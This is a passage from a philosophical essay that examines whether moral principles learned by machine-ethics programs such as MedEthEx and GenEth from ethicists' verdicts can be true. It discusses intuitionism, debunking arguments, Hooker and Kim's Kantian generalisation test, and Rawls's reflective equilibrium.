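No single author gives the whole argument from ethicists' agreement to the truth of a learned principle, but we can put it together from several of them:

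| | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some acts are right, whatever anyone thinks of them. | Ross and Huemer |
| 2 | If an act seems right to someone on reflection, she has some reason to believe that it is right, unless she has grounds for doubt. | Huemer; Ross's comparison with data suggests something similar |
| 3 | Her intuition is also evidence for other people, and better evidence if she is an expert. | Huemer for the first part, the Andersons for the second |
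| 4 | Agreement among people who judge independently is stronger evidence than one person's intuition. | Huemer |
| 5 | Ethicists agree about the training cases, and their agreement is of this kind. | The Andersons for the agreement; nobody for its independence |
| 6 | So the training verdicts are probably right. | Follows from 1 to 5 |
| 7 | If the training verdicts are right, the principle learned from them probably holds for other cases of the same type. | The Andersons; Ross would object |
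| 8 | So the learned principle is probably true. | Follows from 6 and 7 |

Audi doesn't supply any of these premises directly. His account would help explain how anyone knows that harm, benefit and autonomy matter, which the program takes for granted.

Premise 7 is a fairly modest step for MedEthEx, though it looks like the boldest, because the training verdicts and the Andersons' "commonsense inference" already settle sixteen of the eighteen cases. If the scores capture everything that matters and the training verdicts are right, the rule can be wrong in at most two cases.

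But the argument works only if all the training verdicts are right. If four verdicts each have a 95 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 81 per cent. That is still probable, but for a principle that depended on forty such verdicts, the chance would be only about 13 per cent.

Premise 3 raises the question of why ethicists should be the judges. Huemer thinks that anyone who treats her own intuitions as evidence should give other people's the same weight, unless she knows of a defect in them or an exceptional ability in herself. The intuitions of nurses and patients would then be evidence too. To give ethicists' intuitions more weight, the Andersons need to show that ethicists have some special ability.

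### Expertise and consensus

In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) argue that people can gain expertise by "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) had argued that everyone makes ethical decisions daily but that this does not make everyone an expert. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says that the ethicists who help to build an autonomous system should also know the field in which it will work.

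It is plausible that this kind of thinking helps. An ethicist who has discussed hundreds of refusals is more likely to ask whether a patient is depressed, and less likely to confuse being competent with being fully autonomous. But much of this is skill in noticing facts and drawing distinctions. It doesn't follow that she is better at judging how much harm should outweigh a given loss of autonomy, which is what a decision principle needs. (Whether philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable is partly a question for experiments.)

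The Andersons' other argument is from consensus. They say relativists dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook how much ethicists agree on. Biomedical ethics grew out of urgent problems for doctors, nurses and hospital boards, and long discussion of particular cases produced agreement about what to do in them. The Andersons also think that setting out the features of a disputed dilemma, and how strongly each is present, might resolve the dispute or at least show exactly what ethicists disagree about.

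The Andersons cite as an example of consensus that slavery is wrong, which people now generally accept but once did not. This example supports the idea of moral progress, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer truth from agreement, because thoughtful and well-educated people have agreed on something terrible. The Andersons need a reason to think that present-day bioethicists are more like the opponents of slavery than like its earlier defenders. The history of discussion in bioethics is some reason to think so, provided that the discussion had a real chance of leading people to reject mistaken views.

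Their last safeguard is that machines should not act where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, since not choosing is itself a choice. Suppose a patient refuses his medicine and ethicists disagree about whether the reminder system should notify the overseer. The system cannot leave the decision to a human without telling someone about the refusal, which is one of the two disputed options. The safeguard works best when designers can keep the machine out of the disputed situation.

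Susan Anderson had opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions, partly because ethicists disagree about those decisions. In the 2021 interview she relaxes this position for driverless cars. She suggests that they could follow the majority's view about what to do when someone may die, because this might persuade people to accept cars that would cause fewer deaths overall. Her proposal therefore doesn't depend on the majority being right about the dilemmas.

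### Do clear cases make a principle more credible?

Learning from agreed cases removes many mistakes that only some ethicists make, but it keeps any mistake that they all share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five ethicists judge each case independently and that each is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five are wrong about a case is 1 in 3,125, so when they agree they are almost certainly right. Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases something in their common training leads all five to the same wrong answer, and that they judge the rest as before. A majority vote would then be wrong in about 15 per cent of all cases, while about 25 per cent of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

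This happens because five people who are each right 80 per cent of the time agree in only about a third of cases. The restriction therefore removes most of the cases in which the ethicists judged independently, but none of those in which they shared a mistake. If shared mistakes affected only 1 per cent of cases, the restriction would reduce the proportion of wrong verdicts from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent. With these numbers, it stops helping when shared mistakes affect more than about 3 per cent of cases, and we cannot determine from the ethicists' agreement whether they do.

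Restricting the data also makes a principle easier to fit. The kind of rule MedEthEx learns can fit any set of verdicts consistent with the commonsense inference, because the program can add a clause for each case if necessary. So a perfect fit to the training cases shows little more than that the ethicists were consistent.

Only two of the fourteen cases outside the training set test how the program generalises, because the training verdicts already settle the other twelve.

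Clear cases can still make a principle more credible, if there is some reason besides ethicists' agreement to think that they judge these cases correctly. For example, almost any moral outlook gives some reason to talk again to the cancer patient who is mistaken about whether he is dying. It is much less clear that a worker should never even question a fully autonomous refusal when a life is at stake.

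### Is intuition like perception?

One objection to Ross's comparison with sense-perception is that we know roughly how perception works, but know of no similar process by which the wrongness of an act affects an ethicist. When a radiologist sees a tumour on a screen, light from the image reaches her eyes, and if the image had been different, she would have seen something different.

Huemer concedes this difference. He thinks the analogy still holds in a more limited way, because in both cases the facts do not depend on the appearances, and we know about the facts through the appearances. He suggests that intuition may be reliable because people can grasp abstract objects, such as the nature of value, and those who understand an abstract object tend to have accurate intuitions about it. Mathematics offers some support, since people know about numbers even though numbers do not affect their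 senses.

It also seems too strict to demand an explanation before trusting an appearance at all. People were right to trust their eyes long before anyone understood optics. So the objection does not show that intuitions are worthless as evidence.

Without an account of how moral intuition works, it is harder to say whose intuitions to trust. If a radiologist's readings get worse, we can test her eyesight or compare her reports with what surgeons find. But we don't know what makes someone good at moral intuition, or whether ethicists are good at it. The idea that intuition grasps abstract objects doesn't help the Andersons very much either. Someone who understands the nature of value might see that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. It is harder to see how that understanding would help her decide whether a worker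 should press a resigned patient about surgery.

### When different things seem true to different people

Pressing the religious patient hard seems right to the second, paternalist panel of ethicists. By phenomenal conservatism, they are justified in believing it is right until they have reason to doubt it, just as the first panel is justified in believing the opposite. So phenomenal conservatism seems to support two incompatible rules, one learned from each panel.

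This is not a contradiction, because people can be justified in believing something false. But once the panels learn about each other, their disagreement gives each a reason for doubt and leaves both less justified. Phenomenal conservatism alone gives an outsider no way to choose between them. Such disagreement also occurs in practice. Huemer cites a survey that counted 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and 186 that were exclusively monogamous, although most people in the modern West find polygamy clearly wrong.

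He replies that even mostly unreliable intuitions can reveal the truth if the accurate ones fit together. Suppose a detective interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Four each give a different licence number, and the other two give matching numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident in the matching number, since the odds against a chance match are about 145 million to one.

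Ethicists are less independent of one another than these witnesses. Two people who guess whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment will agree half the time. Ten who guess independently will all agree only once in 512 cases, so agreement among ten ethicists would suggest that they weren't guessing, but only if they hadn't influenced each other. Bioethicists read the same textbooks, train in the same departments and discuss the same cases. MedEthEx's answers came from one published discussion and one ethicist's report of a consensus, so they don't show that several ethicists reached the same judgments independently.

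Ethicists' history of discussion with each other therefore supports the claim that they are experts but weakens the claim that their intuitions are independent. Agreement among ethicists who had never talked to each other would be stronger evidence of moral facts, but those ethicists might also be worse judges.

### An intuitionism that corrects the experts

Huemer accepts that culture, emotion and self-interest distort many intuitions, and that evolution probably distorts some. He does not defend everything that seems right to most people, or even to most philosophers, and he thinks these distortions are a reason to give intuitions different weights. In his *revisionary intuitionism*, he relies on large sets of intuitions that fit together. He discounts intuitions that are peculiar to the thinker's own culture, that favour behaviour likely to spread her genes, or that favour the thinker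 herself.

These rules would affect MedEthEx. The Andersons describe respect for patients' autonomy as a fairly recent development in medicine, so the verdict that a worker should accept even a probably fatal religious refusal may reflect one medical culture. The paternalist verdict also has problems, because it flatters doctors. If we set aside the fatal case and kept only the milder religious refusal, where the complications would not be severe, the remaining training verdicts would leave five of the nine cases with fully autonomous refusals undecided, so much of the rule depends on that one verdict.

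Huemer also thinks that concrete intuitions about particular situations are especially open to emotional and cultural bias. Very abstract intuitions are less open to it, but they may seem true only because people are thinking of typical cases. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems true until we imagine two assassins firing at the same man, where the first bullet kills him but the second would have killed him anyway.

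He thinks that mid-level principles, such as that one should keep promises, have both weaknesses. Adding "prima facie" or "in typical cases" makes them safer, but then we can't use them to decide unusual cases. The Andersons want a learned principle to decide those cases, which brings back the risk that the qualification removed. For example, a rule of challenging a less autonomous refusal whenever any harm is at stake seems right for the cancer patient, but less so if the harm is a mild rash.

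Huemer and Ross therefore trust nearly opposite kinds of intuition. Ross was surest of the prima facie duties, which Huemer classes as mid-level. Huemer gives special weight to *formal* intuitions, which restrict how moral judgements can fit together without calling anything good or bad. One example is that if each of two acts is wrong, doing both is wrong. The commonsense inference that extends the Andersons' training verdicts to other cases is much the same kind of principle. So on Huemer's view, the inference may be more trustworthy than the verdicts the program applies it to.

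Formal intuitions can even count against popular moral views. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. Huemer imagines two acts. In the first, Peter loses one unit of welfare and Mary gains two. In the second, Mary loses one and Peter gains two. If each act is wrong because of the harm it does, then doing both is also wrong. But doing both leaves Peter and Mary each one unit better off, which hardly seems wrong. These judgments can't all be true, and Huemer thinks the false one may be the original view about harm. He allows that its defenders could reply in several ways, for example by saying that the first act's harm is no longer of the forbidden kind if the second act accompanies it.

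Huemer acknowledges that formal intuitions cannot produce a decision principle by themselves. They would never show how much a patient's autonomy matters. A revisionary version of GenEth would still have to learn from verdicts about patients, but it would record how each verdict might be biased and give the suspect ones less weight. GenEth does neither, and it gives equal weight to every verdict the ethicist stands by.

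If a hospital put a thousand new refusals to the first panel, a revisionary principle should disagree with some of the panel's answers, but so would a badly learned one. An intuitionist could check whether the disagreements occurred in the cases where bias was most likely. If they did, that would support the principle over the panel, though it would not prove the principle right.

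## The sceptical case that the principle describes only its judges

A sceptic can accept that MedEthEx learned something from ethicists but deny that it learned any ethics. On this view, its four clauses only summarise how some bioethicists judge refusals of treatment. Sceptics have argued for this from the logic of the Andersons' method, the causes of moral intuitions and the history of confident moral mistakes.

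### A dilemma about the experts

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call the Andersons' method one of the better attempts to avoid inferring an "ought" from an "is", but they think it has serious problems. They reject the premise that machines ought to reflect what people value, which could close the is-ought gap, because people often behave in ways that machines shouldn't copy. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

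Learning only from well-behaved people doesn't remove the difficulty. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. If it had trained on a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people. It behaved well because its designers had picked suitable pedestrians, and that choice relied on an ethical standard the wheelchair did not learn. The Andersons likewise chose to learn from ethicists, so they need a reason to trust ethicists over other people.

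Kim and colleagues consider two reasons the Andersons could give. One is the empirical claim that ethicists' intuitions are likely to conform to valid ethical principles. But nobody can check this claim without first identifying the valid principles without relying on ethicists, and the Andersons don't explain how to do that. Kim and colleagues add that anyone who had such principles might as well use them instead of the ethicists' intuitions.

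The other is Ross's view that right and wrong are *non-natural* properties, which science does not study. An ethicist who discerns such a property directly hasn't inferred an "ought" from an "is". Kim and colleagues object that these properties are mysterious, and that the theory is hard to apply when thoughtful experts disagree.

Ross's view that rightness is a non-natural property would not free the Andersons from the first problem, because bioethicists might still be bad at detecting that property. The same is true if rightness is a natural property, as some realists think. So the dilemma depends mostly on the demand for an independent check.

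### Would the same demand discredit perception and logic?

Taken strictly, the demand is that we shouldn't trust any source of belief until we have confirmed its reliability without using it. Nobody can do this for perception, because someone who checks her eyesight with a tape measure still has to look at the tape. Nobody can do it for logic either, because an argument that valid reasoning is reliable is itself reasoning. Kim and colleagues rely on logic throughout, so they can't accept the strict demand.

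A milder demand is that there should be some way for the experts to turn out wrong. Perception meets this demand, because a surgeon may find nothing where a radiologist reported a tumour. The surgeon also relies on her eyes, but the scan and the operation could have disagreed, and two unreliable methods would be unlikely to keep agreeing. Logic does fairly well too, since people who check a proof step by step usually agree about it, even when they dislike its conclusion.

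The milder demand is harder for moral intuitions to meet. Suppose the worker tries again with the cancer patient, who accepts chemotherapy and is glad he did. Someone who thought the worker should have left him alone can admit all this and still say that she was wrong to press him. So the first horn of the dilemma points to a real difference between ethicists' intuitions and a radiologist's readings, though it doesn't show that the intuitions are worthless.

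Kim and colleagues also argue that independent principles would make the experts unnecessary, but this point is weaker. Independent principles might settle only a few cases, and ethicists who did well on those might deserve some trust on the rest, just as we can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water and then trust it for a bath.

Even correct verdicts would not show that the program's principle identifies what makes acts right. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, defend a form of utilitarianism that requires an act to produce enough pleasure, rather than the most possible. They report that it gives the same verdict as the Andersons' theory about when a robot should override an elderly patient's autonomy. The two theories give different reasons why the verdict is right, so we can't use the verdict to determine which theory is true. The Andersons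 prefer Ross partly because his theory allows "needed exceptions", but Lucas and Comstock object that this begs the question, since a utilitarian can deny that the exceptions are needed.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A *debunking argument* explains why people hold a belief in a way that gives no reason to think the belief true. If a woman feels certain that a horse will win and then learns that a hypnotist planted the feeling, she should stop betting on the horse. In Huemer's terms, she has an undercutting reason for doubt.

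The American philosopher Sharon Street applies this kind of argument to values in general. Her target in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is realism, not only about morality but about every kind of value. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is related to the independent truths about value or that it isn't.
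3. If it isn't related, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it is related, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People's values look much as we would expect if selection had shaped them. Across cultures, people think that they owe more to their children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to respond similarly to others who groom them or share food.

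Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than whole moral judgements. In her view, selection shaped these tendencies, and they influenced the judgements people later put into words. She admits the details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on the outline being roughly right.

For the third step, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. One could reply that people have since corrected their course by reflecting on their values. Street answers that we reflect on our values by using some value judgements to assess others. If selection contaminated all our value judgements, it also contaminated the ones we use to correct the rest. An ethicist who resolves a contradiction in GenEth has the same problem, because she can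 only appeal to more of her own judgements.

Huemer replies to Street that we can identify accurate intuitions by how well they fit together, much as we might trust two witnesses to a robbery who report the same licence number. This works well if errors are scattered. But if the robbers had fitted false plates, every careful witness would have reported the same wrong number. Natural selection may have affected everyone's intuitions in much the same way, in which case their agreement would not show that they were true.

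The fourth step compares two explanations of why people value what they do. On the *tracking account*, our ancestors benefited from recognising truths about value. On Street's *adaptive link account*, they benefited because their judgements made them respond to situations in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true. The reflex of pulling a hand back from a hot surface protects people without requiring them to understand anything about value. Similarly, the thought that we should return a favour may have helped our ancestors just by getting them to return favours. Street prefers this account partly because it is simpler, since it explains the judgements without assuming independent truths about value.

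Suppose some intelligent creatures had evolved more like social insects, as Street imagines. Their ethicists might be sure that a patient's life matters only as far as it serves the colony, and that a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient still has useful work to do. GenEth could learn a principle from them as easily as it learns one from human ethicists. If there are independent moral truths but they did not influence natural selection, we have no good reason to expect our principle to be closer to those truths than the colony's.

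However, Street concludes only that realism is false, not that all value judgements are false or that we should stop making them. If truths about value depend on what we value, it is unsurprising that evolved creatures like us get many of them right. So a sceptic who wants to use her argument to show that a learned principle describes only its judges must also assume that any moral truth would be independent of those judges.

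Evolution also explains some of the Andersons' training verdicts better than others. It is easier to see why selection would favour concern about pain and death than why it would favour letting a man die of a curable infection out of respect for his religion. To debunk that last verdict, the sceptic must point to another cause, such as the culture of modern medicine.

### Singer and Greene on the origins of some intuitions

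Peter Singer's *Ethics and intuitions* (2005) makes a narrower argument, questioning why philosophers often reject a moral theory because it conflicts with common intuitions about some case. If those intuitions are "the biological residue of our evolutionary history", Singer argues, it is unclear why they should count against the theory. The Andersons gave up Bentham's utilitarianism because of this kind of conflict.

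Singer draws on experiments by the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. Many people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas linked to emotion when the harm was close and personal, as it is on the footbridge.

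Greene (2007) starts from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people mostly reach moral verdicts through emotion and look for reasons afterwards. Haidt applies this to moral judgement in general, but Greene thinks it is especially true of judgements that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

If Greene is right, a program that learned from people's verdicts on trolley cases might produce a rule against pushing that might only reflect how upsetting people find it. But brain scans alone can't establish this. We also need to judge that the difference between pushing a man and flipping a switch is morally irrelevant, and that judgement looks like another intuition. Similarly, Huemer says Singer relies on the intuition that distance doesn't matter when he argues that we should help starving people far away just as we should help a child drowning in front of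 us.

A more modest argument may be more useful for learned principles. Butterfill's *Lecture 06* quotes Kumar and Campbell (2012), who point out that people may respond differently to two cases that look alike, and that experiments can show that the cause of the difference does not justify it. We should then stop drawing a moral distinction between the cases.

We could examine one distinction in the Andersons' training cases this way. One man refuses medicine because of his religion, and another because he believes false rumours about the medicine. The ethicists count only the first decision as fully autonomous, although an atheist might think that both men are acting on false beliefs. The distinction may well be justified if the ethicists draw it because the religious man's decision fits values he has long lived by, but not if they draw it because it is rude to call a religion false. In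 MedEthEx, the distinction enters through the scores for autonomy, so the learned rule would contain any mistake in those scores without showing where it came from.

### How realists reply

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* challenges the fourth step of Street's argument. Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed, so a realist may still be able to claim that such a relation exists.

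Others think Street's argument proves too much. The lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out this reply. Selection presumably shaped our sense of what we have reason to believe as well as what we have reason to do. If her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. But it seems crazy to say that fossils give us a reason to believe in evolution only if we have certain attitudes.

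Huemer's discussion of evolution suggests how a debunker might answer. An animal that wants to avoid predators does better with true beliefs about where they are. Its values are different because they determine its aims, and selection will favour aims that lead to offspring whether or not those aims are worth having. This difference explains why we can trust our eyes even though they evolved, but it is less clear that it explains how we could know truths about *reasons* for belief. Selection would favour an animal that expects tigers where it has seen them before, but the animal needn't grasp that past sightings are a reason to expect them.

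A third reply accepts that our ancestors gained nothing by grasping moral truths, but connects evolution and value through a third factor. For Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, that factor is pleasure and pain. Selection led people to take pleasure in things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food and their children's welfare, and people came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, many of these judgements are true. Evolution produced the enjoyment and the favourable judgement together, so nobody had to detect that food was good before enjoying it. David Enoch gives a similar argument that starts from the claim that survival is good.

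These replies assume a value judgement of the kind that Street put in doubt. Skarsaune tries to avoid begging the question by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth. If not, many or most of our value judgements are probably false, but realists should accept this anyway. This is a good answer to Street's charge that realists can't give any plausible account of the relation. It won't satisfy a sceptic who wants independent evidence that pain is bad, though it is hard to imagine what such evidence would be.

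Skarsaune's argument supports MedEthEx's assumption that pain is bad for a patient and that relieving it is good for him, so it helps to justify the direction of its scales for harm and benefit. It doesn't establish how much pain would justify questioning his decision, which the learned principle is meant to determine.

### Confident mistakes of the past

The historical argument does not depend on a theory of where intuitions come from. Educated people in many societies confidently approved of slavery and of husbands' authority over their wives. Some of them were very good at thinking about ethics, including Aristotle, who argued that some people are slaves by nature.

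Suppose GenEth had learned from respectable moralists in 1800. They say that if a married woman refuses an operation her husband wants her to have, the surgeon should follow the husband's wishes. They would let a man in the same condition refuse. When GenEth prompts them for a difference between the two cases, they cite a wife's obedience to her husband, and the program adds it as a duty. The resulting principle might be consistent, but it would repeat their mistake for every married woman who refused an operation her husband wanted.

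If past experts shared such errors without noticing, present experts may share some too, but this doesn't tell us which of their judgements are wrong. For example, Plato, Aristotle and Seneca approved of killing deformed infants. Most people would say this shows how badly even great philosophers can go wrong, but Singer, as Huemer explains, takes it as a reason to doubt our own horror at infanticide, which may be peculiar to our culture.

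The best reply is that people used other moral judgements to correct the old ones. Opponents of slavery appealed to beliefs that many slaveholders already held, such as that it is cruel to take a child from its mother. In an 1852 speech, the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that Virginia punished slaves for dozens of crimes. He argued that the state thereby admitted that they were responsible moral beings. Slaveholders could not consistently accept this and treat them as property.

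A sceptic could say that values merely changed, and that we call the change a correction because we hold the later values. But then she can't also use slavery as an example of a mistake, because that relies on our present judgement that slavery is wrong. She can avoid relying on that judgement by arguing only from the disagreement, since defenders and opponents of slavery can't both have been right if there is a moral fact about it. This shows that confidence and education don't guarantee the truth, but it doesn't show that moral judgement as a whole is unreliable.

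The reply works better for moral judgement in general than for a learned principle. Douglass could compare judgements about property, punishment and responsibility, but MedEthEx has only a handful of verdicts about refusing treatment and so has little to correct them against. If an argument about prisons changed its ethicists' minds about autonomy, they themselves would have to change the training cases.

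### Can a machine do without moral intuitions?

Hooker and Kim think designers should avoid the problem by deriving ethical rules from what it takes for someone's reasons for acting to be coherent. Autonomous vehicles are meant partly to avoid human error, and Hooker and Kim argue that machine ethics should also avoid human moral intuitions if those are unreliable. Their approach is *deontological*, meaning that it judges acts by rules or duties, and it develops ideas from the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

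Hooker and Kim start from the claim that every action has reasons. We can write the action and its reasons as an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They then assume the *universality of reason*, which means that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. This leads to a *generalisation test*. An agent must be able to rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does.

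Their main example is a shopper who steals a watch. The test goes as follows:

1. She has two reasons: she would like a new watch, and she can get away with stealing one.
2. If these reasons justify her theft, they also justify theft by anyone else who wants a watch and can get away with it.
3. So she must imagine that all these people steal too, and that her own reasons still apply.
4. But shops would respond by locking up their watches and installing security systems, so she could no longer get away with it.
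5. She can't rationally believe that everyone could act on her plan while her second reason stayed true, so the plan fails and the theft is unethical.

In symbols, her plan passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

Here *a* is the shopper, C stands for her reasons, and A stands for stealing the watch. The last part means that everyone who has these reasons acts on them. P means the whole combination is physically possible, and ◇ means she can rationally believe this. The test comes from ethics, but whether the plan passes depends partly on facts. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

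A thief might try to pass the test by describing her reasons very narrowly. Hooker and Kim give the example of an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Few drivers are in exactly this position, so they could all do the same without provoking a crackdown. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is just that being on time is important. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would soon stop them. Hooker and Kim therefore require the plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning.

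### Where intuition comes back in

It is hard to accept Hooker and Kim's claim that they have "removed any reliance on human moral intuitions" and need human judgement only on matters of fact.

The universality of reason is the least troubling part. It resembles one of Huemer's formal intuitions, that two things alike in every non-evaluative respect are also morally alike. One could call it a requirement of rationality rather than a moral intuition. Either way, we accept it because it seems true when we think about it, and no experiment could confirm it. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to convince readers of the deontological premise behind their tests.

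The step from the second line of the watch example to the third is more doubtful. The thief may agree that anyone in her position would be justified in stealing. She may also know that most of them won't, because they are honest, so her belief that she can get away with it is quite reasonable. The objection that she has no right to take advantage of other people's honesty relies on a moral judgement that doing so is unfair.

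The test also seems to condemn harmless acts. Suppose a woman eats at a certain restaurant on Tuesdays because it is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet meal did the same, it would no longer be quiet. Her plan fails in the same way as the thief's, but there is nothing wrong with having dinner on a Tuesday. Hooker and Kim could perhaps refine the test to permit her dinner, but their reason for doing so would be the intuition that this particular act is obviously innocent.

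Some thefts, however, may pass. A man might be willing to steal only from a shop that had unfairly dismissed his grandmother. If that really is his reason, so few people share it that shops would not need to lock up their watches. Hooker and Kim have two further principles that might condemn him. The first requires agents to choose, among the actions the other principles allow, one they can rationally believe will do the most good. The second forbids interfering with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent.

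This second principle, respect for autonomy, handles slavery better than the Andersons' method does. Enslaving someone interferes with almost everything she might plan to do, so the principle condemns it whatever the experts of the day think. But the principle protects only agents, and many defenders of slavery denied that slaves were fully rational. Hooker and Kim could reply that these defenders were factually mistaken, as Douglass's argument also suggests.

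Hooker and Kim also rely on an intuition about a case when they criticise the Andersons. They imagine a company that uses false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will benefit ten thousand other people. To avoid approving of this, they say, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if only one person stood to benefit. This assumes that the program adds up scores, which MedEthEx does not do. Hooker and Kim expect readers to see without argument that framing the manager is wrong, and most readers will.

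So their approach also faces the dilemma that Kim and colleagues put to the Andersons. If we can't trust ethicists until we have identified valid principles independently, we can also ask how anyone has checked the generalisation test. Still, the approach relies on a few abstract claims rather than many verdicts about patients, which is an advantage by Huemer's standards.

The two methods lead to different advice about the patient who refuses a medicine that would make him only slightly more comfortable. The Andersons' ethicist says the reminder system should not notify the overseer, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying her doesn't interfere with any of the patient's action plans. He may prefer her not to know, but they don't count that preference as an action plan. They also assume that notifying her would do more good, so their principles favour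 it. If notifying her would cost the patient some privileges he planned to use, they would require his informed consent.

Hooker and Kim take this as an example of the risk of relying on intuition, since they find no support for the Andersons' verdict beyond the opinion of the bioethicists the Andersons drew on. But on Hooker and Kim's definition, a nurse who secretly read a patient's diary would not violate his autonomy either, as long as none of his plans suffered. Anyone who thinks she would violate it will conclude that the definition leaves something out. Hooker and Kim can keep the definition and say that her act was wrong for another reason, or not wrong at all, but they can't use the definition to show that they are right.

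## Reflective equilibrium as the source of justification

Ross built ethics on the convictions of thoughtful people, and Hooker and Kim build it on a few abstract claims about reasons. Critics can ask why either starting point is trustworthy. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a starting point need not be trustworthy in advance, because an ethicist can revise any part of it.

The Andersons think their programs use reflective equilibrium. How far they are right depends on the details of the method, which changed a good deal between 1951 and 1979.

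### Rawls's procedure of 1951

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls first says whose judgements to use. A *competent moral judge* has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case, along with what an average person knows about the world. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and allows for her own prejudices. She also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, meaning she has experienced or can imagine them, and gives each the care she would give her own.

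Rawls doesn't require any training in ethics. He assumed that ordinary people, and not only brilliant ones, have moral insight, so a nurse or a former patient could qualify. He also thought that ideologies characteristically claim that only one race, class or institution knows what is just. He objected to such criteria because they have no known connection to knowledge. The Andersons' preference for ethicists is not an ideology in this sense, because they believe that long thought about ethics does have such a connection. But they have to argue for this themselves, since Rawls's procedure doesn't supply the argument.

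He does not define competence by the verdicts people give. If a hospital removed from its panel everyone who wanted to challenge the religious refusal, it could not cite the panel's agreement as support for accepting the refusal, because it would have produced that agreement by choosing who stayed.

Next, Rawls selects the judgements. His conditions for a considered judgement in 1951 were stricter than the later summary about calm, informed and disinterested people:

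- The judge will not suffer or gain personally from her verdict.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
- She feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases.
- She did not reach her verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

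The Andersons' preference for cases on which ethicists agree has a precedent in Rawls. He thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgement that competent people dispute, and he preferred familiar problems because people have had time to reflect on them. However, he excluded hypothetical cases, so any training case invented for discussion would not meet his criteria.

The last condition might also be a problem. Some of MedEthEx's verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock's book. If the two philosophers derived those verdicts from a theory about when to respect a refusal, a program that learned from them might simply recover the theory. Citing the verdicts as support for the theory would then be circular, which is why Rawls added the condition.

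After selecting the judgements, Rawls looks for an *explication* of them, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdict as the judges in every case. The explication should be simple, since a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing, and an average competent person should be able to understand it. The Andersons' one-sentence rule does well by these standards, at least for refusals of treatment.

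An explication succeeds if it reproduces its judges' considered judgements, and it doesn't have to explain what causes them. Rawls says it doesn't matter whether the judges are detecting non-natural properties or expressing emotions that their society gave them. So even if Street or Greene is right about the origins of moral intuitions, an explication is unsatisfactory only if it contradicts a considered judgement or fails to cover one.

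### Four reasons to accept a principle

Rawls considers a principle reasonable to the extent that it passes all four of his tests together. He does not assume that a principle is justified just because it explicates the judges' verdicts.

The first source of justification is the explication itself. If many competent people have judged a wide variety of cases, their individual quirks will tend to cancel out, and a principle that fits their judgments will probably come closer to any moral insight they share than a principle somebody made up. But a prejudice that nearly all the judges share will not cancel out.

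The second test is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after discussing it freely and comparing it with their own judgements. The third is whether the principle can settle questions that troubled people before anyone stated it, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls gives the long dispute about punishment as an example. He compares this test to requiring that a scientific theory predict new facts.

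The fourth test is whether people keep the principle when it conflicts with some of the judges' considered judgements. Rawls observes that people often blame others for traits those others would have had no matter what they chose. When reminded of the principle that nobody should be condemned for such traits, people frequently keep the principle and decide that their judgement was wrong. Ideally the mistake can also be explained, for example by a false belief about the facts or an admitted bias, but Rawls doesn't insist on this.

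So the causes of a judgement can help an ethicist decide whether to give it up, though they don't help to decide whether a principle explicates the judgements.

### What changed in 1971

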